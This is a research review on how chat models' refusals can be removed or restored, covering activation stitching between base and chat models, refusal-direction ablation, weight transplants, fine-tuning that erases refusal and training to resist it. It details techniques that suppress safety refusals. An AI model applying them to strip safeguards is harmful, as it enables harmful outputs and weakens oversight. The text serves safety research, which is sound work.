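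This can work without a learned stitch because the chat model's later layers were fine-tuned from the base model's, which take exactly these activations as input. But fine-tuning doesn't train them to keep that ability, so the stitched model could produce gibberish, and researchers have to check that it doesn't. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, stitched base and fine-tuned versions of two language models to study how fine-tuning changes their judgments. He compared the two versions' activations with CKA and measured how well each stitched model predicted 40 ordinary texts. He also tested the two extreme cuts, where one version supplies almost all the layers and the result should match that version alone. In 15 of 16 cases, the stitched model's ability to tell two kinds of text apart was within 0.05 of the intact model's, on a scale where 0 means guessing.

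### Where six chat models stop refusing

Sharma and Trivedi tested six pairs of base and chat models on 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, labelled each response as a refusal, compliance or degenerate output (text that is not a real attempt to answer). A second judge agreed with 93% of the labels in a small check. The refusal rate excludes degenerate responses. When all 100 responses count, its 95% interval extends at most about 10 percentage points either way.

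The flip depth is the shallowest layer at which the stitched model's refusal rate falls to

(chat model's rate + base model's rate) / 2

| Chat model | Flip depth | Refusal rate after deep stitches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | about 31% | Almost zero |
| Mistral-7B | about 31% | Almost zero |
| OLMo-2-13B | about 35% | About half the original rate |
| Qwen2.5-14B | about 58% | Down to the base model's rate, which is already high |
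| Qwen2.5-7B | about 75% | About half the original rate |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | about 88% | About half the original rate |

A model can flip and still refuse many requests. At layer 21 of 28, 65% of Qwen2.5-7B's real responses were still refusals. The halfway point for Qwen2.5-7B is high because its base model also refuses fairly often.

Degenerate output is a serious problem for Llama-2-7B. For stitches beyond about 30% of its depth, 52% of responses were degenerate, compared with at most 10% for each of the other five models. At layer 10, where it flips, the stitched model refused 28 requests, complied with 34 and produced degenerate text for 38. At layer 15, Sharma and Trivedi report a refusal rate of 3% of all responses in one analysis and 12% of non-degenerate responses in another. If both figures describe the same responses, only about 25 of the 100 were non-degenerate, compared with 62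 at layer 10. The stitch clearly stops Llama-2 from refusing, but often stops it from answering too. Part of the cause may be that its base model never learned the chat format.

The percentages also make the flip layers look more exact than they are. The paper reports different flip layers in its main results, its control experiments and its comparison of the two stitching directions.

| Chat model | Main results | Controls | Both directions |
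|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (32 layers) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 21 | 24 | 17 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT (32 layers) | 28 | 21 | 22 |

Sampling error may explain some of this. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate fell only from 65% at layer 21 to 58% at layer 26, so an error of a few points can move the halfway crossing by several layers. In all three versions, Llama-2 flips in the first third of its layers and the other two models flip well past the middle. The versions differ on whether Tülu flips later than Qwen2.5-7B, and by how much.

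### Other behaviours flip at other depths

Sharma and Trivedi compared the stitched models' next-token probabilities with those of the intact base and chat models. As the stitch moves deeper, these probabilities gradually become more like the base model's, but refusal falls at a different rate. At layer 15, the stitched Tülu model's predictions were already much closer to the base model's than to the chat model's, yet it still refused 89% of harmful requests. In Llama-2, refusal had already fallen to 45% at layer 10, where the predictions were still closer to the chat model's.

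The experiments also tested whether the models decline offers of power and whether they avoid agreeing with a user's stated opinion just to please them (sycophancy). The models answered 100 questions on each behaviour in their own words. With deep stitches, most models accepted power 60 to 80% of the time, but Qwen2.5-14B still declined it in about 70% of its answers. Resistance to sycophancy disappeared at 19 to 25% of depth in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu, and at 46 to 60% in the Qwen and OLMo models.

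Tülu is therefore among the first models to become sycophantic and among the last to stop refusing. Sharma and Trivedi suggest that because Tülu was trained to imitate example answers, without later reinforcement learning, the changes may be superficial and easy for a stitch to remove. That could explain the sycophancy result, but the same training produced the refusals, which persist. Flip depth seems to depend on the behaviour and the pair of models, rather than being a property of the model as a whole. This fits Laubrock's results for two models, where a change in how well they recognised AI-written text came from the early layers and an improvement in judging negated statements came from the middle ones.

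### What the controls rule out

Replacing the residual stream is a drastic intervention, and perhaps any change of that size would stop a model from refusing. Sharma and Trivedi tested this and other explanations at the flip layers. The table gives the percentages of responses that were refusals, compliance and degenerate output, in that order. (Some rows don't add up to 100.)

| What replaces the chat model's activations | Llama-2-7B, layer 10 | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 24 | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, layer 21 |
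|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 / 3 / 0 | 93 / 4 / 3 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Base activations for the same text | 28 / 34 / 38 | 56 / 41 / 3 | 61 / 18 / 17 |
| Own activations plus equal-sized noise | 98 / 1 / 1 | 93 / 6 / 1 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Own activations plus the rotated difference | 96 / 0 / 4 | 93 / 4 / 3 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Base activations for unrelated text | 0 / 0 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 96 | 0 / 0 / 95 |
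| Chat model's average activation | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Noise as large as the difference between the base and chat activations left refusal intact. So did the actual difference after a random rotation, which keeps its size but changes its direction. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain the flip from refusal to compliance. Activations from unrelated text produced gibberish instead of compliance, even when they came from the chat model. So a chat model complies only if the base model's activations represent the user's request, not whenever it loses its own representation of it.

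To test whether the stitch simply undoes a roughly uniform shift that fine-tuning causes in all activations, Sharma and Trivedi averaged the difference between the two models' activations over many prompts and added this fixed vector to the chat model's activations. Refusal stayed at 94% in both Llama-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, so the flip must depend on how the two models' activations differ at each token. Adding only the part of the average difference that lies along the refusal direction had no effect at layer 10 of Llama-2 and lowered refusal to 80% at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B.

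A partial replacement isn't enough either. Sharma and Trivedi mixed the activations of the two models as

(1 − λ) · chat + λ · base

Refusal didn't change until λ exceeded 0.5, and it fell steadily between 0.75 and 1. The chat model's later layers can apparently still produce refusals when half of their input comes from the base model.

A different kind of control replaces only a few consecutive layers of the chat model with base layers and keeps the chat layers on both sides. If one layer were responsible for refusal, replacing that layer should remove it. In Llama-2, windows of one, two or four base layers left refusal at 94 to 99%, regardless of position. Windows of eight layers lowered it to 33% for layers 3 to 10 and to 57% for layers 9 to 16, but had no effect if they began at layer 14 or later. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu, even eight base layers never lowered refusal below 88% and 72%,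 respectively. The layer where a model flips is therefore the point at which the base model has replaced enough of the layers that contribute to refusal, rather than the location of refusal itself.

Neither where fine-tuning changed the weights most nor the size of the activation difference reliably predicted flip depth across 29 combinations of model pair and behaviour.

### Removing refusal and installing it

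Even a clean flip doesn't show that refusal depends only on the first k layers, because fine-tuning may also have changed later layers in ways that only have an effect when they follow the chat model's early layers. Suppose fine-tuning trains layer 8 to mark a request as "to be refused" and layer 20 to turn this mark into an apology. Replacing the activations at layer 8 with the base model's then removes refusal because the mark is missing, but refusal also depends on layer 20.

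The reverse stitch can reveal such a dependence. It runs the chat model's first k layers and then the base model's remaining ones:

Bₙ ∘ … ∘ Bₖ₊₁ ∘ Cₖ ∘ … ∘ C₁

In the example, the reverse stitch wouldn't produce refusals until k reached 20. If all the changes that cause refusal were in the early layers, the reverse stitch would start producing refusals at about the depth where the ordinary stitch removes them.

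For refusal, the two depths are close. In this comparison, the ordinary stitch flips at layer 17 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 22 in Tülu, and the reverse stitch had already reached the chat model's full refusal rate by those layers. In Llama-2, the ordinary stitch flips at layer 10, and the reverse stitch reached 90% of the chat model's rate at layer 14. The depths were also close for power-seeking, where the two stitches crossed their halfway points within about three layers of each other.

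Sycophancy behaves more like the example with two separate changes. The ordinary stitch made Llama-2 and Tülu sycophantic within the first quarter of their layers, but the reverse stitch never made their base models resist sycophancy as well as the chat models do. In Mistral-7B it did, but only at layer 23 of 32. Installing emergent misalignment or a trained backdoor also took many more fine-tuned layers than removing it.

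Sharma and Trivedi call refusal localised in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu. This is reasonable if it means that the early and middle layers are enough to install refusal, but it doesn't mean that the later layers contribute nothing. Set the base model's refusal rate to 0 and the chat model's to 1. At the flip layer, the chat model's later layers alone produce 0.5 by definition, while its earlier layers alone produce about 1. Two independent contributions that simply added up would total 1, not 1.5. So there seems to be some overlap, with later layers that can partly stand in for the earlier ones. (A total above 1 could also arise because no model can refuse more than 100% of requests.)

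*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends a similar comparison for any claim that fine-tuning acts in the late layers. The fine-tuned late layers are attached first to the base model's early layers, then to the fine-tuned early layers. If they work much better with the fine-tuned early layers, they depend on changes fine-tuning made there. The paper also found that models can learn identical responses with different dependencies between early and late layers, so two chat models that refuse the same requests may differ in what their early and late layers contribute to the refusal.

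### Refusal seems to have several sufficient sets of layers

Weight transplants provide a further check. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of a safety-trained model's weights into the original model it was trained from, then tested these hybrids on requests that the safety-trained model refuses and the original answers. Copying the second half of the layers is nearly the same as an ordinary stitch at mid-depth, and copying the first half is nearly the same as a reverse stitch.

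For RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained reasoning model with 28 layers, the second half alone produced 44 refusals on 100 harmful requests and the first half alone produced 24. Both halves together should produce about 100, more than the sum of 68, so here they depend on each other more than they overlap. In a second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, the first half produced 18 refusals on 30 requests from one benchmark and the second half produced none. On another benchmark, each half produced only 2 refusals on 30 requests. The apparent location of refusal therefore varies with the requests as well as the model.

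Zong and colleagues then copied only the MLP weights, which gave far more refusals than copying the attention weights (61 compared with 8 for RealSafe on the 100 requests). They divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added the most helpful block at each step. They chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches, but that block alone gave only 13 refusals out of 100. Six of the seven blocks gave 64, and adding the last one lowered this to 61. The hybrid with all seven also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, chosen because the safety-trained model tends to refuse them. Evidently, a block can be the best single choice without being sufficient, or even necessary once others are in place.

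Individual neurons provide similar evidence. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods for selecting the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal in each of four models. The two selections shared only 3 to 6% of their combined neurons, about ten times the overlap expected by chance, but editing either set was enough to install refusal. The paper concludes that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", where many small sets of neurons can produce it.

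Removing one part of a network at a time can understate that part's importance, because other components may take over its work, which is called self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows, for behaviours other than refusal, that a component's importance depends on which others are still available. This may be why replacing short windows of four layers in Llama-2 had almost no effect. The same layers could matter a great deal if their neighbours were missing too.

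Refusal may also consist of several processes at different depths. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examined two groups of features in the chat model Gemma-2-9B. One produces refusals that mention the harmful content, and removing it affects the output only from layer 20 on. The other produces more general deflections, and removing it affects the output from layer 9. Not every model relies on a single refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tried to find one in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing the best candidate turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Another candidate suppressed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

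*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. Chaudhury inserted activations from the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B into its base version and measured how much more probable preferred answers became relative to rejected ones. A LASSO regression then singled out one middle layer of 16. This is weak evidence that refusal depends on one layer, because LASSO tends to keep one of several similar predictors and drop the rest, and neighbouring layers are similar. The experiment also used a single small model and only 80 pairs of answers, which concerned helpfulness as well as harm.

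### The depth can move

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied six chat models that had stopped refusing after further fine-tuning. The researchers inserted the original chat model's activations into each fine-tuned model at one layer, for every token of the request and the response. Refusal returned abruptly at a depth that ranged from about 50% of the way through a Tülu model to 83% of the way through Yi-1.5-9B.

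These depths differ from Sharma and Trivedi's even where both papers studied the same chat model. For OLMo-2-13B, the transition was about halfway through the network, compared with a flip at about 35% when the donor was the base model. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were about 67% and 58%. Each measurement locates where two particular versions of a model differ, and another pair can differ at other depths.

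Lee and colleagues then tested whether a developer could preserve refusal by protecting the layers up to the transition. When they repeated the fine-tuning with those layers frozen, the models again stopped refusing, and the transition moved to later layers (from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28 in Llama-3.1-8B). Freezing did help when only a few harmful examples had entered the training data, as might happen by accident. The transition depth therefore correctly describes one change to the model, but it does not mark a fixed site of refusal.

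They also found that the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after losing their refusals. A linear classifier trained on the original chat model usually ranked harmful requests above harmless ones when applied to the altered model. In three base models with no refusal training, a classifier ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 91 to 94% of the time, compared with 95 to 98% in their chat versions. A classifier given only the words of the request did so about 84% of the time. Refusal training may therefore do less to help models recognise harm than to connect that recognition to their response. If so, later layers could in principle learn to refuse using the base model's activations.

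### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

In a controlled experiment, Sharma and Trivedi found models whose later layers can do this. They trained their own chat models from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B because released chat models differ in their data, training method and much else. The training data was 40% harmful requests with refusals and 60% ordinary requests with helpful answers.

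They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction from two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + UV

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers. With rank 8, U has 8 columns and V has 8 rows, which leaves 65,536 numbers to learn. All the trained models refused 99 to 100% of the test requests, compared with 4% for Llama's base model and 40% for Qwen's. The table shows the layer at which stitching in the base model's activations moved the refusal rate halfway back to the base model's rate.

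| Model and method | 1,000 examples | 5,000 | 5,000, second seed | 5,000, three passes | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (32 layers), full | 30 | 31 | Never | Never | 31 |
| Llama, LoRA rank 8 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| Llama, LoRA rank 64 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Qwen (28 layers), full | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Qwen, LoRA rank 8 | 26 | Never | Never | 26 | 26 |
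| Qwen, LoRA rank 64 | Never | Never | Never | 26 | 26 |

On the same data, full fine-tuning made refusal much harder to reverse in Llama. When the fully fine-tuned Llama models did stop refusing, at layers 30 and 31, they mostly produced degenerate text instead of complying. Qwen kept refusing at greater depths than Llama with every method. The amount of data, number of passes and adapter rank had no consistent effect.

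These results limit the paper's broader claim that the remaining fine-tuned layers cannot restore what training installed. The fully fine-tuned models still refused when their last few layers received the base model's activations. Full fine-tuning may have trained many layers at once to produce refusals, including late ones that can detect harmfulness directly from those activations. To support this explanation, researchers would need to check that the stitched models still answer harmless requests, since late layers that made the model refuse everything would give the same results.

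An early flip in a released model doesn't show that the model learned refusal through LoRA. Sharma and Trivedi's mixtures taught little besides refusal, while a commercial chat model also learns many other things. They say their experiment doesn't explain the flip depths of the released models.

### Training a model to recover

Whether refusal survives also depends on how long the stitch stays in place. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced only the activations for the request and let the chat model write the response with its own layers, Llama-2 kept refusing at every stitching depth. When the stitch stayed in place throughout the response, Llama-2 almost never refused if the stitch was at layer 15 or later. In Tülu, the refusal rate with a stitch at layer 28 was 72% for the shorter stitch and 34% for the longer one. The chat model apparently gets another chance to refuse with each token it writes.

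*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found something similar in a multilingual model. Adding a harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass made refusal more likely for about two layers before the effect faded. Adding it again at every generated token restored much of the model's refusal. Other learned behaviours may depend more on the request. When *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) gave fine-tuned models the base model's stored states for earlier tokens, their learned habits mostly disappeared.

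Sharma and Trivedi used this to train a more robust version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They stitched in base activations at layer 10 for 70 harmful requests and the first ten tokens of each response. They then removed the stitch and trained the model to continue with "Wait, I shouldn't help with this", followed by its usual refusal. They also included ordinary requests in the training data to keep the model helpful.

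The table compares this with other methods on 312 new harmful requests. Prefix training teaches a model to refuse even after the beginning of a harmful answer. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations to make harmful answers as likely as possible, and teaches it to refuse anyway. The last column uses XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. All figures are percentages.

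| Training | Refused, stitch on request and ten tokens | Refused, stitch on whole response | Refused, textual jailbreaks | Answered, harmless XSTest requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 35.3 | 51.0 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 60.6 | 43.5 | 68.5 | 85.6 |
| Training against the stitch | 95.4 | 65.1 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Prefix training | 96.9 | 83.8 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 98.4 | 97.9 | 88.2 | 36.8 |

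Training against the stitch raised refusal from 54.8% to 95.4%, far more than ordinary refusal training on the same requests did. Refusal was also at least 95% with the stitch at any other tested layer from 2 to 30. But when the stitch stayed in place for the whole response, refusal reached only 65.1%. The 95.4% figure is for stitched models, although the paper's introduction presents it as an improvement on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Refusal of actual jailbreaks rose from 51.0% to 74.6%.

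Latent adversarial training gave the best protection on all three measures, but the model then answered only 36.8% of the harmless XSTest requests, less than half as many as before. It also answered 84.6% of ordinary requests instead of 99.0%, and followed precise instructions less reliably. Training against the stitch lowered the XSTest answer rate by about ten points and left the rate on ordinary requests almost unchanged.

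The refusal rate was 95.4% under the ten-token stitch and 65.1% under the longer one, which suggests that the model learned to recognise when it has begun a harmful answer and stop. It can do this once its own early layers are restored after ten tokens. Prefix training teaches the same skill without a stitch and does about equally well on the ten-token test. The model must also have learned to refuse some requests from base activations alone, since its refusal rate under the longer stitch rose from 35.3% to 65.1%. This didn't happen in Llama-2-7B-chat. With a stitch at layer 19 for the whole response, none of the trained versions refused more than 4.7% of the requests, including those with latent adversarial training.

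## Do different models share the features that carry refusal?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from several developers, with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing each model's refusal direction from its residual stream mostly stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. There have since been exceptions, such as GPT-OSS-20B, but the result made it plausible that chat models learn the same refusal feature.

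### Thirteen directions or one feature

The result could hold even if the feature differs between models. Subtracting one average activation from another gives a vector for any model, and the vector will affect refusal if the model's decision depends on whatever distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. One model might represent whether a request would hurt someone. Another might represent whether it resembles the requests that its developer's staff marked for refusal, and a third might mostly react to words such as "bomb". All three could have an effective refusal direction on a standard set of harmful requests. The models would differ on requests that have only some of these cues, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

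Each model has its own coordinates, so researchers can't compare the 13 vectors directly. They can map a donor model's direction into a receiver model and check whether it has the same effect there.

### Moving a direction without a map

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, took a refusal direction from LLaDA-8B-Instruct and applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which starts from a masked answer and fills in the tokens over several steps, while Llama-3 is autoregressive and writes one token after another. Removing the direction from LLaDA itself lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 97% to 0%, as measured by stock phrases such as "I cannot". A direction found with English prompts also worked on Chinese ones, and vice versa, so the feature doesn't seem to be tied to one language within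 LLaDA. The same direction caused "no measurable change" in Llama-3.

Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that the direction is specific to diffusion models. But they applied it to Llama-3 directly, without a learned map, and would probably have got the same result even if the two models shared the feature, because each model could represent it in a different direction. Activations in both models have 4,096 numbers, and two unrelated directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096 = 1/64. Removing one direction therefore removes only about 1/4,096, or 0.02%, of the squared length of the other.

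A control experiment in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the map between models matters. The researchers tested steering vectors for refusal on multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of the refusing answer. In Llama-2-7B, this probability was 74% without steering and 89% with the model's own vector. The vector from Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 45% when applied directly, but raised it to 85% when a linear map first converted the vector into Llama-2's coordinates.

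### A map that already contains the answer

Using a map creates the opposite risk: the direction may transfer successfully even if the models have nothing in common. Let A hold the donor's activations on the harmful and harmless prompts, one row per prompt, and let B hold the receiver's. The donor's refusal direction is a weighted sum of the rows of A. If c lists the weights (positive for harmful prompts, negative for harmless ones), the two models' own directions are

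donor: cᵀA  receiver: cᵀB

Now suppose that researchers fit the map M on the same prompts. If there are no more prompts than numbers in an activation, and the rows of A are linearly independent, least squares finds an M with AM = B exactly. The mapped direction is then

(cᵀA)M = cᵀ(AM) = cᵀB

The result is the receiver's own refusal direction, and it would be the same if A contained random noise. The donor therefore contributes only the list of which prompts were harmful. With more prompts, the fit is no longer exact, but the map is still biased toward the answer the researchers hope to find.

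Huang and colleagues fitted some of their maps in this way and others on prompts for a different concept. They transferred harmfulness vectors among three chat models and used a classifier to count harmful outputs. The table shows the percentages.

| Steered model | No vector | Own vector | Donor | Map fitted on harmfulness prompts | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 96 | Qwen2-7B | 96 | 94 |
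| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 96 | Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 36 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 | 88 | Llama-2-7B | 90 | 42 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 | 88 | Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 100 | Llama-2-7B | 96 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 100 | Qwen2-7B | 98 | 64 |

With maps fitted on the harmfulness prompts, the transferred vectors work about as well as each model's own, as we would expect from the algebra. For harmfulness, they probably used the direction along which the differences vary most instead of the average difference, but that is also a weighted sum of activations, so a similar argument applies. They also found that a vector from a model with 0.5 billion parameters raised harmful outputs to 88% in a model with 7 billion, but to at most 54% in the small model. This result has the same problem. They fitted that map on concept-specific prompts too, so it may have rebuilt the large model's own vector.

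The last column is much better evidence, because those maps were fitted without harmfulness prompts. Harmful outputs still rose from 4% or less to between 32% and 94%. Some part of the harmfulness direction must therefore relate to the rest of the activations in a similar way in all three models. The lower rates don't necessarily mean that the remainder of the direction is model-specific. A map fitted on a narrow set of prompts may lose directions that hardly vary in those prompts, and harmfulness could be one of them.

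The vectors also didn't transfer better within a family. The two Llama models reached only 36% and 38% with each other's vectors, but 94% and 64% with Qwen2's. Huang and colleagues also tested random maps, which did no better than chance, but they ran this control only on the multiple-choice concepts, not on harmfulness.

### Seven models steered with one another's directions

Sudakov and colleagues used maps they had trained on about a thousand general instructions rather than on harmful prompts, and tested all 42 ordered pairs of their seven chat models. For each token, their method maps the steered model's activations into the donor's space, shifts them along the donor's refusal direction, and maps them back. It also maps the unshifted activations back and applies only the difference between the two results to the steered model, which keeps out the map's reconstruction error.

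The table shows the percentage of 387 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark that led to an unsafe answer, according to a safety classifier. Each row is a steered model, and each column is the donor of the direction. (The paper's own labels are confusing here, because its tables call the steered model the donor.)

| Steered model | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 2B |
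|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 90 | 88 | 34 | 49 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81 | – | 81 | 40 | 37 | 84 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 69 | – | 8 | 9 | 80 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66 | 38 | 46 | – | 65 | 34 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51 | 23 | 46 | 6 | – | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 24 | 26 | 2 | 3 | – | 30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 13 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 26 | – |

To interpret these numbers, we need to know how often each model gives unsafe answers without steering and how often it does with its own direction. Sudakov and colleagues plot both rates as averages over all pairs, but don't list them for individual models in their tables. We can infer the unsteered rates from one of their baselines, which pairs each layer of the steered model with a single layer of the donor. Qwen2.5-3B has more layers than any other model, so when it is the donor, some of its layers have no partner.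 Its refusal direction apparently sits at one of these layers, so the baseline changed nothing. Under this baseline, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to about 4% of requests, and the other five models to at most 0.5%. These are presumably their unsteered rates. We can't infer the rates with each model's own direction in this way.

Most of the directions clearly had an effect, including many from other families. How well a direction works depends more on the individual donor and receiver than on whether they are related. Llama directions average 81% in other Llama models and only 38% in Qwen models, but Qwen directions do even worse in other Qwen models, averaging 26%. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B works in Llama models about as well as directions from other Llama models do. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma are hard to steer with any direction, and the two smaller Qwen models are poor donors even for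 Qwen2.5-7B.

The small Qwen models may be poor donors because their directions weren't good refusal directions to begin with. Subtracting a refusal direction should make a model refuse less, and subtraction was the best setting in every receiver for directions from the other five models. But adding the direction worked better in 6 of 12 cases for directions from the two small Qwen models. Adding also seems to have worked best when Qwen2.5-3B received its own direction. If a vector doesn't control refusal as expected in its own model, its failure in other models is weak evidence about whether models share refusal features.

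The results also depend on how the researchers chose the strength of the intervention. They picked the sign and strength separately for each pair of models by testing several values on 39 harmful requests. The map had not been trained on refusal data, but this tuning used some from the steered model. When they kept the strength that suited the donor, transfer rates within the Llama family hardly changed, staying between 69 and 90%. Rates for the direction from Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80–91% to 10–43% in the Llama models. So the maps between families seem to have roughly preserved the direction but not how large a shift along it should be.

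Trying several strengths makes a random control more important, because a strong enough push in almost any direction might disrupt refusal. Shnaidman and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2025) showing that seemingly harmless directions can substantially increase compliance with harmful requests. Sudakov and colleagues compare their maps with other maps, but not with random directions sent through the same maps. A random direction seems unlikely to produce effects of 80 or 90%, but the effects of 10 or 20% are harder to interpret without this control.

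### A failed transfer may be a failed map

In two apparent failures, the information needed for transfer was present, but the map that best fitted general activations did not carry it. In the table, the direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B gives only 8% unsafe answers in Llama-3.1-8B. Sudakov and colleagues also tested a simpler map that pairs layers by counting back from the end of each model, and with it the same direction raised unsafe answers to 97%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the rate for that direction rose from 40% to 95% with another of the maps.

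This is a version of a general problem with stitching, where a stitch may fail only because training missed a better one. Direct matching trains a map to reproduce activations as a whole, and refusal is a small part of them. A map can also do well on a benchmark of general instructions and still distort the refusal direction.

Some failures persisted across all seven mapping methods in the paper. No direction from another model made Gemma-2-2B answer more than 34% of AdvBench requests unsafely, or Qwen2.5-7B more than 44%. These failures are the best candidates for model-specific parts of refusal. For Gemma, a poor fit between the models is a serious alternative explanation, because the maps involving Gemma were also the worst at matching ordinary activations. The results also depend on the benchmark. On HarmBench, a second set of requests, the Llama directions made Qwen2.5-7B answer unsafely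 about half the time, compared with about a quarter on AdvBench.

A low rate of unsafe answers also doesn't prove that a model still refuses, because if the intervention makes the model write gibberish, the classifier will probably label the output safe. To show that a feature is specific to one model, researchers would have to show that the receiver's own direction works, that the map transfers other features well, and that the receiver still refuses coherently after the transfer.

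### Refusal as a mixture of concepts

Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, moved refusal directions in a different way, without fitting a map between activations. Cristofano first measured directions for the same 20 concepts in both models, such as mathematics, legal language and deception. If the columns of D and R hold these concept directions for the donor and receiver, the method looks for weights w such that

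donor's refusal direction ≈ Dw

and then uses Rw as the receiver's refusal direction. The weights work like a recipe. If refusal is two parts deception and one part legal language in the donor, the method mixes the receiver's directions for deception and legal language in the same proportions.

Cristofano tested eight pairs and suppressed the reconstructed direction in each receiver. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the receiver refused.

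| Donor | Receiver | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Ministral-3-14B | 98 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ministral-3-3B | 95 | 14 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-VL-2B | 92 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Ministral-3-14B | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.6V | 97 | 1 |

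The controls are better than in the other experiments. In four pairs, a random direction lowered refusal by only 1 to 3 percentage points. In the pair with the weakest transfer, the real direction lowered refusal by 81 points, while a recipe for mathematics raised refusal by about 1 point. The receivers' scores on a mathematics test fell by at most 1.2 points, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the drop in refusal.

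These controls show that the reconstructed direction matters for refusal, but they don't show that it came from the donor. Cristofano says the method used no harmful prompts or refusal labels in the receiver. But according to the appendix, one of the 20 concepts contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, and another contrasts compliant answers with refusals. The receiver's columns therefore include something very close to its own refusal direction. If the recipe puts most of its weight on that direction, the method will find an effective direction whichever donor it uses. Repeating the experiment without the concepts that involve harm or refusal would show how much of the effect depends on them.

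The paper offers some evidence that refusal directions in different models combine similar concepts. Across the 20 concepts, the profiles of the refusal directions in Qwen3-VL-2B and Ministral-3-14B had a correlation of 0.87. Both had large components for deception, safety warnings and legal language. Part of this correlation is unsurprising, though, because we would expect refusal to be connected to harmful requests in both models.

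Other details make the numbers harder to rely on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found no single direction in GPT-OSS-20B whose removal produced many coherent answers, whereas Cristofano reports that 88% of the model's responses complied. The two papers used different interventions and may have used different models. Cristofano describes GPT-OSS-20B as an anonymised internal model, but OpenAI has a public model with that name. Cristofano also reports using 300 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which contains only 100.

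### Recognising harm and refusing

Even a perfectly controlled transfer wouldn't show that two models refuse in the same way. Suppose two chat models both represent how harmful a request is. The first refuses when this value passes a threshold, while the second weighs it against signs that the user has a good reason to ask. If researchers find the harm direction in the first model, map it into the second and remove it there, the second model will stop refusing because it no longer represents the request as harmful, even though the two models use harmfulness differently when deciding whether to refuse.

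The usual prompts can't separate the two. Shnaidman and colleagues, for example, dropped every harmful request that their model answered before they computed the direction. The remaining harmful requests were all refused, while the harmless ones came from an ordinary instruction dataset, whose requests a chat model normally answers. The resulting direction mixes two differences:

refused harmful − answered harmless = (answered harmful − answered harmless) + (refused harmful − answered harmful)

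Each term is the average activation on that kind of request. The first bracket compares harmful and harmless requests that the model treats alike, so it mostly reflects recognition of harm. The second compares harmful requests that get different responses, so it is closer to the decision to refuse. If the two groups were not equally harmful, the second bracket would also reflect some harm recognition. Researchers could also use harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. If the second bracket transferred between models as well as the first, this would be much stronger evidence for a shared refusal mechanism.

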